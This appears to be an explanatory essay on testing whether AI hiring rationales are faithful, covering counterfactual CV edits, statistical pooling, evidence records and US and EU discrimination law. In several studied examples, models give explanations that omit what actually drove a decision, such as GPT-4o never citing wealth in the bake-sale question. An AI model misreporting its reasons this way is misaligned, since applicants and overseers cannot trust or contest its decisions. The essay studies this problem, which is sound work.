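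### How pooling treats an unusual case

A statistician can combine reliable figures from a large group with the very limited data in one file. Matton and colleagues do this when they measure the faithfulness of explanations.

In their method, an auxiliary model (GPT-4o) first lists the concepts in each question, meaning pieces of information such as the candidates' ages. It then writes edited questions that remove one concept or, in a test of social bias, swap it between the two people described. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited question and the answers to the original, averaged over the edits:

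*D* = Σ *p*′(*y*) ln[*p*′(*y*)/*p*(*y*)],

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *p*′(*y*) its probability after the edit. An edit that moved the rejection rate from 40% to 70% would score 0.18, and one that moved it from 40% to 44% would score 0.003.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of an effect, and a question usually has fewer than ten concepts, so the correlation between effects and citations is also unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore use Bayesian hierarchical models, which estimate the individual cases together with the pattern they share, so that data from each case informs the estimates for the others.

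The estimates of each concept's effect rest on the assumption that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. This pulls the estimates toward zero, strongly if most concepts in the category have little effect. The faithfulness estimates rest on a second assumption, that a model's scores on different questions cluster around a common mean. This mean is the faithfulness score for the dataset, and it pulls each question's score toward it.

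A simplified version shows how strong the pull can be. If a question's own data give a score *r* and the average is *m*, the combined estimate is

*w r* + (1 − *w*) *m*, with *w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across questions, and *s* is the standard error of this question's score. Suppose a model's explanations average 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, with τ = 0.3. The score for one applicant's file is −0.4, which suggests that the explanations for it mostly cite the wrong things, but its standard error is 0.6. The weight *w* is then 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.56, a fairly good score despite the applicant's evidence of unfaithfulness. With a standard error of 0.15, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate −0.16.

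Pulling each score toward the average improves accuracy for most applicants. Among hundreds of files with noisy scores, many of the extreme scores are due to luck, and the pull reduces that error. But if one applicant's file really does provoke unfaithful explanations, the method understates the problem, because it treats an unusual result as partly an error. And if the model's explanations are usually unfaithful, the rationale for an applicant with little evidence of their own gets a worse score because of other applicants' results. Whether that is fair depends on whether the other files are a good guide to this one, which is again the problem of the comparison group.

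Matton and colleagues had to make that choice too. In the social bias test, the auxiliary model sorted the concepts into 40 categories, but some appeared in few questions. Race appeared in only 6 of the 30, so they merged the 40 categories into three: identity, behaviour and context. Evidence about wealth or gender then affected the estimates for race. In a hiring study, an "employment history" category might combine career breaks with job titles and dates. If the model largely ignored titles and dates, pooling them with the break would shrink the break's estimated effect.

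More data from the applicant's own file reduces the pull of the average on the estimated effect of the break. It reduces the pull on the faithfulness score less, because running the model again doesn't add concepts to the CV.

The tested models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all several generations old. Their dataset scores were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62 respectively in the social bias test, and 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30 on 30 medical exam questions. The uncertainty was considerable, with a 90% interval from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o's score of 0.56.

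The uncertainty was greater still for single questions. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and cited the ambiguity of the question. When the edit removed the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the one who had asked for help, though the question was no less ambiguous. Wealth had by far the largest effect of any concept in the question, and none of the explanations cited it. GPT-4o's score for this question was −0.34, but the interval ran from −0.92 to 0.28, so even 50 answers to each version weren't enough to tell whether the overall score was negative. The evidence about wealth alone was much clearer, and an applicant who complains about one omitted factor needs only the evidence about that factor.

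### The presumption in Teamsters

American employment law can use averages without calculating a probability for each person. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the federal government sued a national trucking company and the drivers' union for discrimination. Black employees made up 5% of the company's workforce and employees with Spanish surnames 4%. Of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames. The government supported these figures with testimony about more than 40 individual incidents.

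The Supreme Court agreed that discrimination had been the company's standard operating procedure. It held that this finding created a presumption in favour of each group member who had unsuccessfully applied for a driving job. The company had to show that it had rejected that person for a lawful reason, for example because somebody better qualified had applied.

The presumption can apply even when the probability of necessity is one half or less. If 50 members of the group had applied for 5 vacancies, most would have been rejected even under a fair system, yet the presumption would apply to each of the 50 until the company rebutted it. The average result shifts the burden of proof to the company, which then has to produce the evidence it holds about the individual. This avoids the problem that selective employers pose for the doubling rule.

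An equivalent rule for rationales would require proof that a model regularly rejects people because of career breaks and regularly omits the breaks from its reasons. A court could then presume that it did both in this applicant's case. But the pattern in *Teamsters* was deliberate and close to total. An effect of 4 points would hardly count as standard operating procedure, and most applicants with breaks would have received the same decision without them. Federal appeals courts have also generally refused to allow this method in individual suits, so an applicant would normally need to be part of a class action.

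### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of group claims about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the software relies on "proxy indicators", such as employment gaps, that disadvantage protected groups. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, so the case now rests mainly on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a group, whatever its purpose. She allowed most of the amended claims to proceed in June 2026.

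In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, describes their statistics as showing a gap between actual and expected rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure the size of the difference in rejection rates. With a million applicants in each group and rejection rates near 50%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points would produce 18 standard deviations and a relative risk of about 1.03.

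Workday opposed certification on 10 November 2026. It also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim, which she had provisionally certified in May 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, on which the court has not ruled. Workday says employers make the decisions and configure the tools differently. It also says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs have evidence of a disparity but not yet of what the software contributed to it. They would need rejection rates for comparable applicants with and without the tools to show that contribution.

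Workday says the applicants in the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference. People join a lawsuit like this because employers keep turning them down, so they would mostly report failures from both sets of employers even if the features raised the rejection rate substantially.

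One plaintiff's complaint is closer to a dispute about reasons. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Jill Hughes was told in rejections that she did not meet a job's minimum requirements, though she says she did. If she is right, those reasons were false, but not necessarily unfaithful.

Lin has not certified any class, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that members of the age group could still bring individual cases if she breaks it up on the terms Workday wants. Each would then have to prove that the software had scored or screened their application, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of them.

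## The view that re-running the applicant's own file can prove the claim

An experimenter can test a language model's decision about one applicant by giving the model the same file again, or a copy that differs in one respect. The model's parameters don't change when it reads a CV, and nothing carries over from one run to the next unless the employer's software feeds earlier output back in. In toxic-injury cases, a patient who took a drug and fell ill cannot live through the same year again without it, so the evidence comes from groups and only sets bounds on the probability of necessity.

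Supporters of this view think re-running the applicant's own file avoids most of the trouble with averages. The applicant doesn't have to choose a comparison group, because the edited copy of their own file is the comparison. The employer's 90% rejection rate doesn't matter if the model would usually accept this applicant without the break. The evidence also passes the test Enoch and colleagues proposed, because re-runs would probably show no effect if the break didn't influence how the model treats this file.

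Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, distinguish the effect of a factor on one text from its average effect. If *f*(*x*) is the rejection tendency of file *x*, and *x*′ is a copy without the break, the effect of removing the break from this file is

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*).

The average effect is the mean of such differences over many files. At temperature 1, an experimenter has to estimate both terms of each difference from repeated runs. The re-runs must also use the employer's model, version, prompt and settings, which an applicant normally can't get without the employer's help.

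### Experiments on the career-break file

The experimenter begins by re-running the unchanged file to estimate how often the model rejects it. If the model nearly always rejects the file, the applicant was not just unlucky. If it often accepts the file, another run might have led to an interview, but this doesn't yet show whether the break affected the decision.

The re-runs also produce new rationales, which may differ from the original. Luo and colleagues calculate that two explanations of the same question differ on whether to credit a given factor 11.4% of the time on average for Qwen3.5-9B and 6.2% for Gemma-4-12B, both small open models. Some re-runs of the applicant's file might therefore cite the break. That would be a useful lead but not proof, because those rationales may be no more faithful than the ones that don't cite it.

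To test whether the rationale is incomplete, the experimenter removes the break from the file. If the model becomes less likely to reject the applicant, the break was counting against them and the rationale left it out. If the likelihood of rejection stays the same, the break may have had no influence, or another weakness may have been enough for rejection on its own. If rejection becomes more likely, the break was helping the applicant, who has no reason to complain that the rationale omitted it.

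To test the rationale, the experimenter adds the supposedly missing experience to the file, for example "Managed a team of six technicians" under one of the jobs. The line doesn't have to be true, because the test concerns the model's response to the text. If the model rejects the edited file as often as the original, the lack of management experience probably made no difference.

A fall in rejections is harder to interpret, because a good enough qualification helps almost any application. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* added preferred qualifications to CVs or removed required ones, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified version in 96% of pairs. Adding management experience might therefore reduce rejections even if the model had never considered its absence. A fairer test would also re-run the file with a different, equally impressive qualification that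 the rationale didn't mention. If that helped just as much, the result would be no particular evidence that the stated reason explained the rejection.

Both tests also need a control for the effect of editing the file at all. The control for the added line is an irrelevant line of the same length in the same place, such as "Worked in a building with six laboratories". The control for the removed break is to remove an equally long detail that shouldn't matter. If the control changes the rejection tendency as much as the real edit does, the experiment has shown only that the result for this file is sensitive to editing.

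Suppose the effects of the two real edits are measured against their controls. The possible results are then as follows.

| | Adding management experience reduces rejections | Adding it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the break reduces rejections** | The rationale is incomplete, but its stated reason probably mattered | The rationale is incomplete and probably unsound, as a charge of pretext predicts |
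| **Removing the break makes no difference** | No sign of unfaithfulness | Something else caused the rejections, or the two weaknesses were each enough |

Even simple edits can go wrong. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports a manual check of 80 pairs of CVs, in which four pairs were removed for minor errors, including cases where a skill had changed only in the summary. A career break may also appear in both the summary and the employment history, and an edit that misses either one leaves the break in the CV.

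### Rastogi's repair test

Rastogi ran the test that supplies a missing fact, but on encyclopedia questions rather than job files. He used six open models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and had them choose from four or six options.

After a model said what was missing from the profile of an option it had rejected, he asked the question again under five conditions. In one, he changed nothing, to check that the model would repeat its choice. It did in all 1,264 cases, because he had switched off random sampling. In another, he added the supposedly missing fact to the rejected option's profile. In a third, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to that profile. In the last two, he added one or the other of these sentences to the profile of an option that the model hadn't mentioned.

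The main comparison covered about 380 four-option questions put to three of the models. In 25 questions, the model switched to the rejected option when Rastogi added the named fact but not when he added the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), with a *p*-value of 0.021 after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. So the named fact had more influence than an irrelevant sentence, although the two edits had the same result in more than 90% of the questions.

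Rastogi had designed the study to detect a different effect. If a model rejects options because they lack a certain fact, adding that fact to an unmentioned option that also lacks it should make that option more attractive too. This happened in 17 questions, compared with 6 in which only the irrelevant sentence had the effect. The corrected *p*-value was 0.2428, which neither establishes the effect nor rules it out. When the same models chose among six options, the effect on the unmentioned option was significant, but only because of one model. The effect on the rejected option was not significant. Neither effect was significant in the other three models.

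The clearest result did not depend on the content of the stated reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the models' choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than when he added it to the unmentioned one (36 questions against 9, corrected *p* = 0.0008). The rejected option was often the runner-up, so a small disturbance may have been enough to move it into first place. But the effect reversed when Rastogi measured the probability the models gave each option, rather than only their final choice. He tested three explanations for this disagreement and found no support for any of them.

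The control edit to the applicant's file therefore has to go in the same place as the real edit. An irrelevant line among the hobbies would be a poor control for a new line in the employment history. The two lines should also read equally naturally. Rastogi's facts and controls differed in how predictable their wording was to the models, and in the third of questions where this difference was smallest, the odds ratio for the main comparison fell to 2.00 (*p* = 0.099, uncorrected). He concludes that his comparisons put bounds on an effect but don't establish one.

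An error in the software that read the models' answers would also have changed the findings. When a model named its choice and then explained which option it had ruled out, the program sometimes recorded the rejected option as the choice. This happened in 17.1% of the answers that Rastogi could check. Six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant with the error left in, and four were significant after he corrected it. A program that counts rejections in the applicant's re-runs could make a similar mistake with an answer that discusses rejection before recommending an interview, so someone should check a sample by hand.

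We can learn little from these results about how often rationales for job applicants are sound. Four kinds of fact, such as dates of birth and names of directors, account for 98% of the questions, and the competing options appeared together in a single prompt. The design is more useful to the applicant than the odds ratio.

### What an applicant can prove by reading

An applicant can refute some rationales without running the model. In Rastogi's data, about 32% of the specific reasons were false complaints that anyone could have spotted by comparing them with the profile. The share was almost the same whether he had asked for a reason or the model gave one unprompted. But a false reason isn't necessarily unfaithful, as the line about supervising six technicians showed.

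In such a case, the experimenter can't add the qualification the model said was missing, because the CV already has it. Rastogi excluded these cases from his repair test for that reason. But the experimenter could delete the line about the technicians. If rejections then increased by more than a control edit could explain, the line must have been helping the applicant, so the model had not ignored it. "No evidence of managing staff" would then be a poor account of how the model treated the file, as well as a false description of the CV. If deleting the line changed nothing, the model may have overlooked it.

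The other 68% of the reasons would survive a careful reading. An applicant who receives one of those needs an experiment.

### Removing everything the rationale leaves out

Luo and colleagues remove factors for a different purpose. Their method, the removal wrapper, first asks a model for an answer and an explanation. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question and deletes those not credited in the explanation. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing the original or its earlier answer, and the user receives only this new answer and its explanation.

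They tested the method only on questions where a user's hint about the answer had changed the model's answer. They scored faithfulness with Matton and colleagues' correlation, but used a simpler measure of influence. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. This is an easy task for the method because a hint is simple to separate from the rest of the question.

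The second task used 100 questions designed to provoke social stereotypes, with 30 answers to each version of a question. Here the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B (0.78 to 0.79), and the uncertainty intervals overlapped for every model. The explanations left out fewer influential factors for Qwen3.5-27B (12 to 6) and Gemma (19 to 10), but not for Qwen3.5-9B (15 to 16). Qwen3.5-9B was the least consistent about which factors it credited, so the method deleted different things each time and introduced new differences between the answers.

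The removal wrapper changes the decision to fit the explanation, so it doesn't test whether the original explanation was faithful. An employer could use it to prevent hidden influences on future decisions, but a good rationale from the second run wouldn't show that the rationale the applicant received was faithful. The method also does nothing about unsound reasons.

Comparing the first and second decisions could still be informative. If a model usually rejected the full file but usually accepted the shortened one, something missing from the rationale must have contributed to the rejections, unless the shortening itself was responsible. The comparison wouldn't show whether that factor was the career break. It would also work badly with a short rationale. "No evidence of managing staff" refers to almost nothing in the CV, so applying the method literally would delete nearly the whole file,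 and there would be good reason to reject what was left. For this applicant, removing one suspected factor at a time is the better test.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Changing a fact in a CV also changes its words, and a model might respond to the words rather than the fact. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. Without the paraphrase comparison, the gender result would have looked like evidence of bias.

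Re-running the unchanged file doesn't solve this, because it measures only the randomness in the model's output. Yang and colleagues also re-examined a study of how two Llama models respond to edits in patients' descriptions of their symptoms. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits had a larger effect than random variation between runs could explain, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing the same proportion of the text. The proportion matters because in two of the three decisions they tested, paraphrasing more of the text changed more answers. For example, when the models decided whether a patient could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text rose from 5% to 60%.

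Supporters of re-running can reply that the same controls do find real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked two Llama models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. They also found a subtler effect in short biographies of professors and nurses. Making the subject female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce an even chance to about 38%. The model was nearly certain about most biographies, so few of its answers changed.

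Paraphrases are an imperfect control because rewording can shift the meaning slightly. That makes the test stricter, so a real effect may fail it. For a single applicant, the test would compare the edited file with several paraphrases of the original file, each changing about as much text as the edit.

Removing the career break can also change other facts about the applicant. Deleting the line about it leaves an unexplained gap between two jobs. Extending the previous job to fill the gap adds two years of experience. Moving the later jobs earlier to close the gap makes the most recent job end two years ago. Similarly, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* adds a university alumni network to CVs to signal race, but acknowledges that it may also signal prestige, region or academic focus.

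The best answer is to remove the break in several ways. One version could extend the previous job, another could leave the dates blank for every job, and a third could replace the break with ordinary work that adds nothing relevant. Each change has different side effects. If rejections fall in all three versions but not when the file is only paraphrased, the break is the most likely explanation. If they fall only when the previous job is extended, the model may have been rejecting the applicant for too little experience.

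The complaint about the rationale concerns the CV that the model actually read, so an edit that removes the break should change as little else as possible. Without the break, the applicant might have had two more years of work and perhaps a team to manage. Toker and colleagues build such consequences into their synthetic CVs. They specify which facts depend on which others, change one, recalculate the facts that depend on it, and have a language model write the new CV. This shows how a model would treat someone with a different history, but nobody knows what this applicant's career would have been without the break.

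### Proxies elsewhere in the file

Removing a fact from one line of the file may not hide it from the model, which can sometimes infer it from other details, known as proxies. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore, varying the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could infer ethnicity almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash's macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.97 with all the details present. Removing the hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference, but removing the languages as well reduced the score to 0.13.

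Details other than languages can also reveal an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, point out that Tan and colleagues removed the languages last, so they never tested what the other details revealed on their own. Chen and Xiao gave all 620 of their CVs the same language entry and varied only a passage about community involvement, activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

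The applicant's CV could contain other clues to the break, such as a "return to work" course. If the experimenter removes the break but leaves the course, the model may still infer the break and keep rejecting the file. An unchanged rejection rate is therefore weaker evidence for the employer than a clear fall is for the applicant. The experimenter can reduce this problem by removing the clues together as well as separately, and in more than one order.

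But a model that can infer a fact doesn't necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao asked for suitability scores, they found that any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points out of 100. So an applicant who points to a proxy still has to show that removing it changes the decision.

Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a rationale before the verdict could increase the differences between groups for some models. If the employer asked for a rationale in the prompt, the experimenter has to ask for one in the re-runs too, even when only counting rejections.

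### Rankings that depend on other applicants

Some systems ask the model to choose between applicants. The result for one file then depends on the files it is compared with, so re-running it alone would be a different experiment. The order of the files can also matter. Chen and Xiao had models compare CVs in pairs and found that models forced to choose mostly picked whichever CV came first. In the forced comparisons, minority candidates appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. When the prompt allowed a tie, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

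This objection limits what the applicant can test without the employer's records. An experimenter who has them can still re-run the decision with the same competing CVs, order and permitted answers, and edit only the applicant's file. If the system scores each CV separately and the top ten get interviews, the experimenter can re-run the applicant's CV alone, but needs the other scores to know whether a higher score would have led to an interview. The career-break example avoids the problem because the model assessed that file without comparing it with others.

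### Sensitivity to wording and layout

Scoring each CV separately doesn't make the scores stable. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote CVs for 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations. They presented each candidate's qualifications in five ways: as bullet points, in paragraphs, with extra padding, in more polished prose, and with the sort of errors software makes when extracting text from a document. An automatic check excluded versions that had lost required facts or gained new skills.

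Each model scored every CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job. When they changed only the presentation, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons had a different result, depending on the model. Some of these changes were minor, because a tie that became a one-point lead also counted. But only a fifth of the original pairs had candidates of equal strength, so those pairs can't account for all the changes. The best-performing model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78% of the time, yet 29.6% of its comparisons changed with the presentation. All the models were small, and presentation may affect larger ones less.

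For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, text extraction errors changed 47% of comparisons, more than any other kind of presentation. The experimenter therefore needs the exact text that reached the employer's model, which may differ from the document the applicant uploaded. If the original text had jumbled dates and the re-run uses a clean copy, a fall in rejections might have nothing to do with the career break.

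An employer could argue that no edit can prove anything when scores are this unstable, but then the instability is also a problem for the employer's rationale. If changing the layout of this CV reduces rejections as much as adding management experience does, the applicant has not shown that the career break caused the rejection, but "no evidence of managing staff" does not adequately explain it either.

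## The view that the organisation must prove its rationale true

Nearly every experiment on the applicant's file needs something that only the employer has. The employer wrote or bought the prompt, can find out which version of the model read the file, and may have kept a log of the run. The applicant has only a copy of the CV and a one-line rationale. Supporters of this view conclude that the employer should have to show that its rationale was true or lose the dispute.

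The burden of proof decides which side loses when nobody establishes a fact. It matters most when evidence is missing, which is likely for a rationale that a model wrote months ago. As an invented example, suppose an employer rejects 1,000 people and 300 of the rationales are unfaithful, but records good enough for a conclusive test survive in only 100 cases, 30 of them unfaithful. If applicants carry the burden, 270 of the 300 people with unfaithful rationales lose without anyone examining what the model did.

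Reversing the burden doesn't obviously help. The employer would lose all 900 cases without records, including 630 in which its rationale was faithful, so the new rule would produce more than twice as many wrong results as the old one. Supporters can reply that the employer controls how many records survive. It has a reason to keep none if it wins every case without them. If it lost those cases instead, it would start keeping records. If records survived in 950 cases, the employer would lose 50 for lack of evidence, and only about 35 of those losses would be wrong.

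An employer might point out that applicants can already get its records by suing, through discovery, in which American courts order parties to hand over relevant documents. But an applicant normally reaches discovery only after alleging enough facts to make the claim plausible, and discovery cannot recover a log that nobody kept. Under the federal rules, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. An employer that deleted its logs on a routine schedule, before it had any reason to expect a dispute, faces no such presumption.

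### The records a later test needs

To re-run a decision faithfully, an experimenter needs most of the following.

| Record | Why the experimenter needs it |
|---|---|
| The text of the file as the model received it | Software may have jumbled or dropped parts of the document the applicant uploaded |
| The full prompt, including the job description | Different instructions may produce different decisions |
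| The exact version of the model | Another version may treat career breaks differently |
| The temperature, other sampling settings and any seed | These settings control how much the decision varies between runs |
| The complete output in its original order | A rationale written after the decision cannot have influenced it |
| The other applicants' files and their order, if the model compared them | The result for one file may depend on the others |
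| Any weights and cut-off applied to the model's scores | The same score can lead to an interview under one cut-off and a rejection under another |

Most of these records are a few pages of text for each applicant, so they are cheap to store. Some may not exist. For example, the GPT-6 models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested have no seed to record, which matters if the question is whether this particular run would have ended differently.

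American federal rules require most private employers to keep job applications for a year, but they cover records employers have made and don't require them to log each run of a model. California has gone further since October 2025, requiring employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

A complete log is still not enough if nobody can run the model. On its deprecations page, Anthropic commits to giving developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. In August 2025 Anthropic gave notice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models Matton and colleagues tested, and retired it that October. An applicant whom an American employer rejected on 1 August 2025 had 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or 300 days in many states. The applicant could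 therefore have filed in time in January 2026 over a decision made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three months after Anthropic's public interface stopped offering it.

A provider can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but an experimenter would still need Anthropic's cooperation to run a retired one. Employers can avoid this dependence by using a model whose parameters they can download and keep. They should also log the dated version of the model they use, because providers have offered model names that always point to the newest version.

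### Challenging the accuracy of the stated reasons

How much the missing records matter depends on what the applicant wants. The applicant may complain that the stated reasons were inaccurate, claim that a protected trait such as sex played a part, or only want someone to look at the application again.

American credit law comes closest to a direct rule against unfaithful rationales. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must notify the applicant within 30 days. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the official commentary of the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, those reasons must "accurately describe the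 factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the rejection, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of a car.

The accuracy requirement excludes unsound rationales, and the rule on principal reasons excludes rationales that leave out something important. Almost any detail in a file has some slight influence, but the organisation has to give only the principal reasons. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

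For a conventional scoring system, a lender can calculate the reasons. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If *s*ⱼ is the applicant's score on factor *j* and *m*ⱼ is that average, the lender reports the factors with the largest shortfall,

*m*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ.

The hiring system that Ul Haq and colleagues tested could produce reasons in this way, because it adds up separate scores. Suppose an applicant scores 24 for skills and 9 for experience, and the averages for people who only just pass are 22 and 16. The applicant falls short only on experience, by 7 points, so the reason is "relevant experience".

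That reason would describe the arithmetic accurately. But a language model produced the 9, and the career break may have lowered it. Under the commentary, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a lender could apparently comply without telling the applicant anything about the break. Regulation B therefore sets a different standard from faithfulness in Luo and colleagues' sense.

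A model that reads a loan file and writes "reject" fits the rules less well, because it has no list of scored factors. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", and for judgmental systems the commentary refers to the factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but here no person made the decision. The lender must still give accurate reasons, and has no obvious way to do so except by testing what the model responds to. If a lender combines a scoring stage with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

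The lender's duty to be accurate doesn't reverse the burden of proof. A borrower who sues would ordinarily have to prove that the notice was inaccurate, and would need the lender's records to do it.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but left the commentary on accurate reasons in place. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and that the rule took effect on 21 July. The rule removes the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center lists the same three changes as the major ones. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig,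 says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation.

A borrower may therefore find it harder to challenge a neutral factor for disadvantaging a protected group, but can still complain that the lender misreported its reasons. Winning that complaint doesn't make the lender's real reason unlawful.

### Claiming that a protected trait played a part

A job applicant has no equivalent of Regulation B, because American federal law doesn't generally oblige private employers to explain a rejection. The applicant would normally have to claim discrimination on a ground such as race, sex, age or disability. A career break is not one of these grounds, so the applicant would have to show, for example, that the model penalised the break because it suggested motherhood, or that penalising breaks excludes more women than men without a sufficient business justification.

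When there is no direct evidence of discrimination, courts usually follow a sequence from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). A qualified applicant from a protected group first shows that the employer rejected them and kept looking. The employer must then offer a lawful reason, and the applicant must show that this reason was a pretext for discrimination. The employer never has to prove that its reason was true, but supporters of the present view would require it to.

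Evidence of an unsound rationale would help at the last step but might not be enough. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a court can disbelieve the employer's reason and still find no discrimination. *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) confirmed that disbelief, together with the initial evidence, can support a verdict for the applicant. Many federal courts also protect an employer that honestly believed a mistaken reason. Similarly, the model that overlooked the line about supervising six technicians gave a false but faithful reason. It is less clear whose honesty would count if a recruiter sincerely passed on a rationale that misreported what had influenced the model.

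Some claims require but-for causation, meaning that the employer would have decided differently without the trait. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, roughly as an experimenter does with an edited file. The Court also said that a decision can have several but-for causes. The applicant would not lose merely because the lack of management experience also mattered, but could lose if that lack alone was enough for rejection.

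Since 1991, applicants have had an easier test for discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. They only have to show that the trait was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. An employer that then proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and any order to hire the applicant, though it may still have to pay the applicant's legal fees. So American law sometimes makes an employer prove what would have happened without the factor, once the applicant has proved that the factor mattered.

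European law moves the burden earlier. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union restated the rule that the applicant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. National law may allow statistics as part of the applicant's evidence. If the court is still unsure after the burden has moved, the employer loses, whereas under the American pretext sequence the applicant would lose.

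### When the employer won't explain

Meister's case was about what happens when an applicant can't get the information needed for that first step. She was a Russian engineer, born in 1961, whose degree Germany recognised. Speech Design rejected her twice for the post of experienced software developer, without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and origin, and asked for the file of whoever got the job.

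The CJEU held that she had no right to that information, but that a complete refusal to provide it could be one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination. The national court could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise and had never interviewed her. The CJEU had taken the same position in *Kelly*. In that case, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* summary, a rejected applicant for vocational training wanted to see his competitors' qualifications.

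The principle did not help Meister much. According to the National Law Review, Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim because it found no evidence of discrimination and did not think the employer's refusal to disclose information was enough alone. An applicant will therefore probably need other evidence too if an employer refuses to disclose anything about its model.

An older case is more favourable to applicants. Danfoss, a Danish company, paid its staff individual supplements for mobility, training and seniority. A union acting for two female employees showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average, but the women could not find out why any particular man earned more than they did. The Czech government office Úřad vlády ČR summarises the result in *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*. If a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that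 women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. The court reasoned that she would otherwise have no effective legal protection, because she could establish only a difference in averages.

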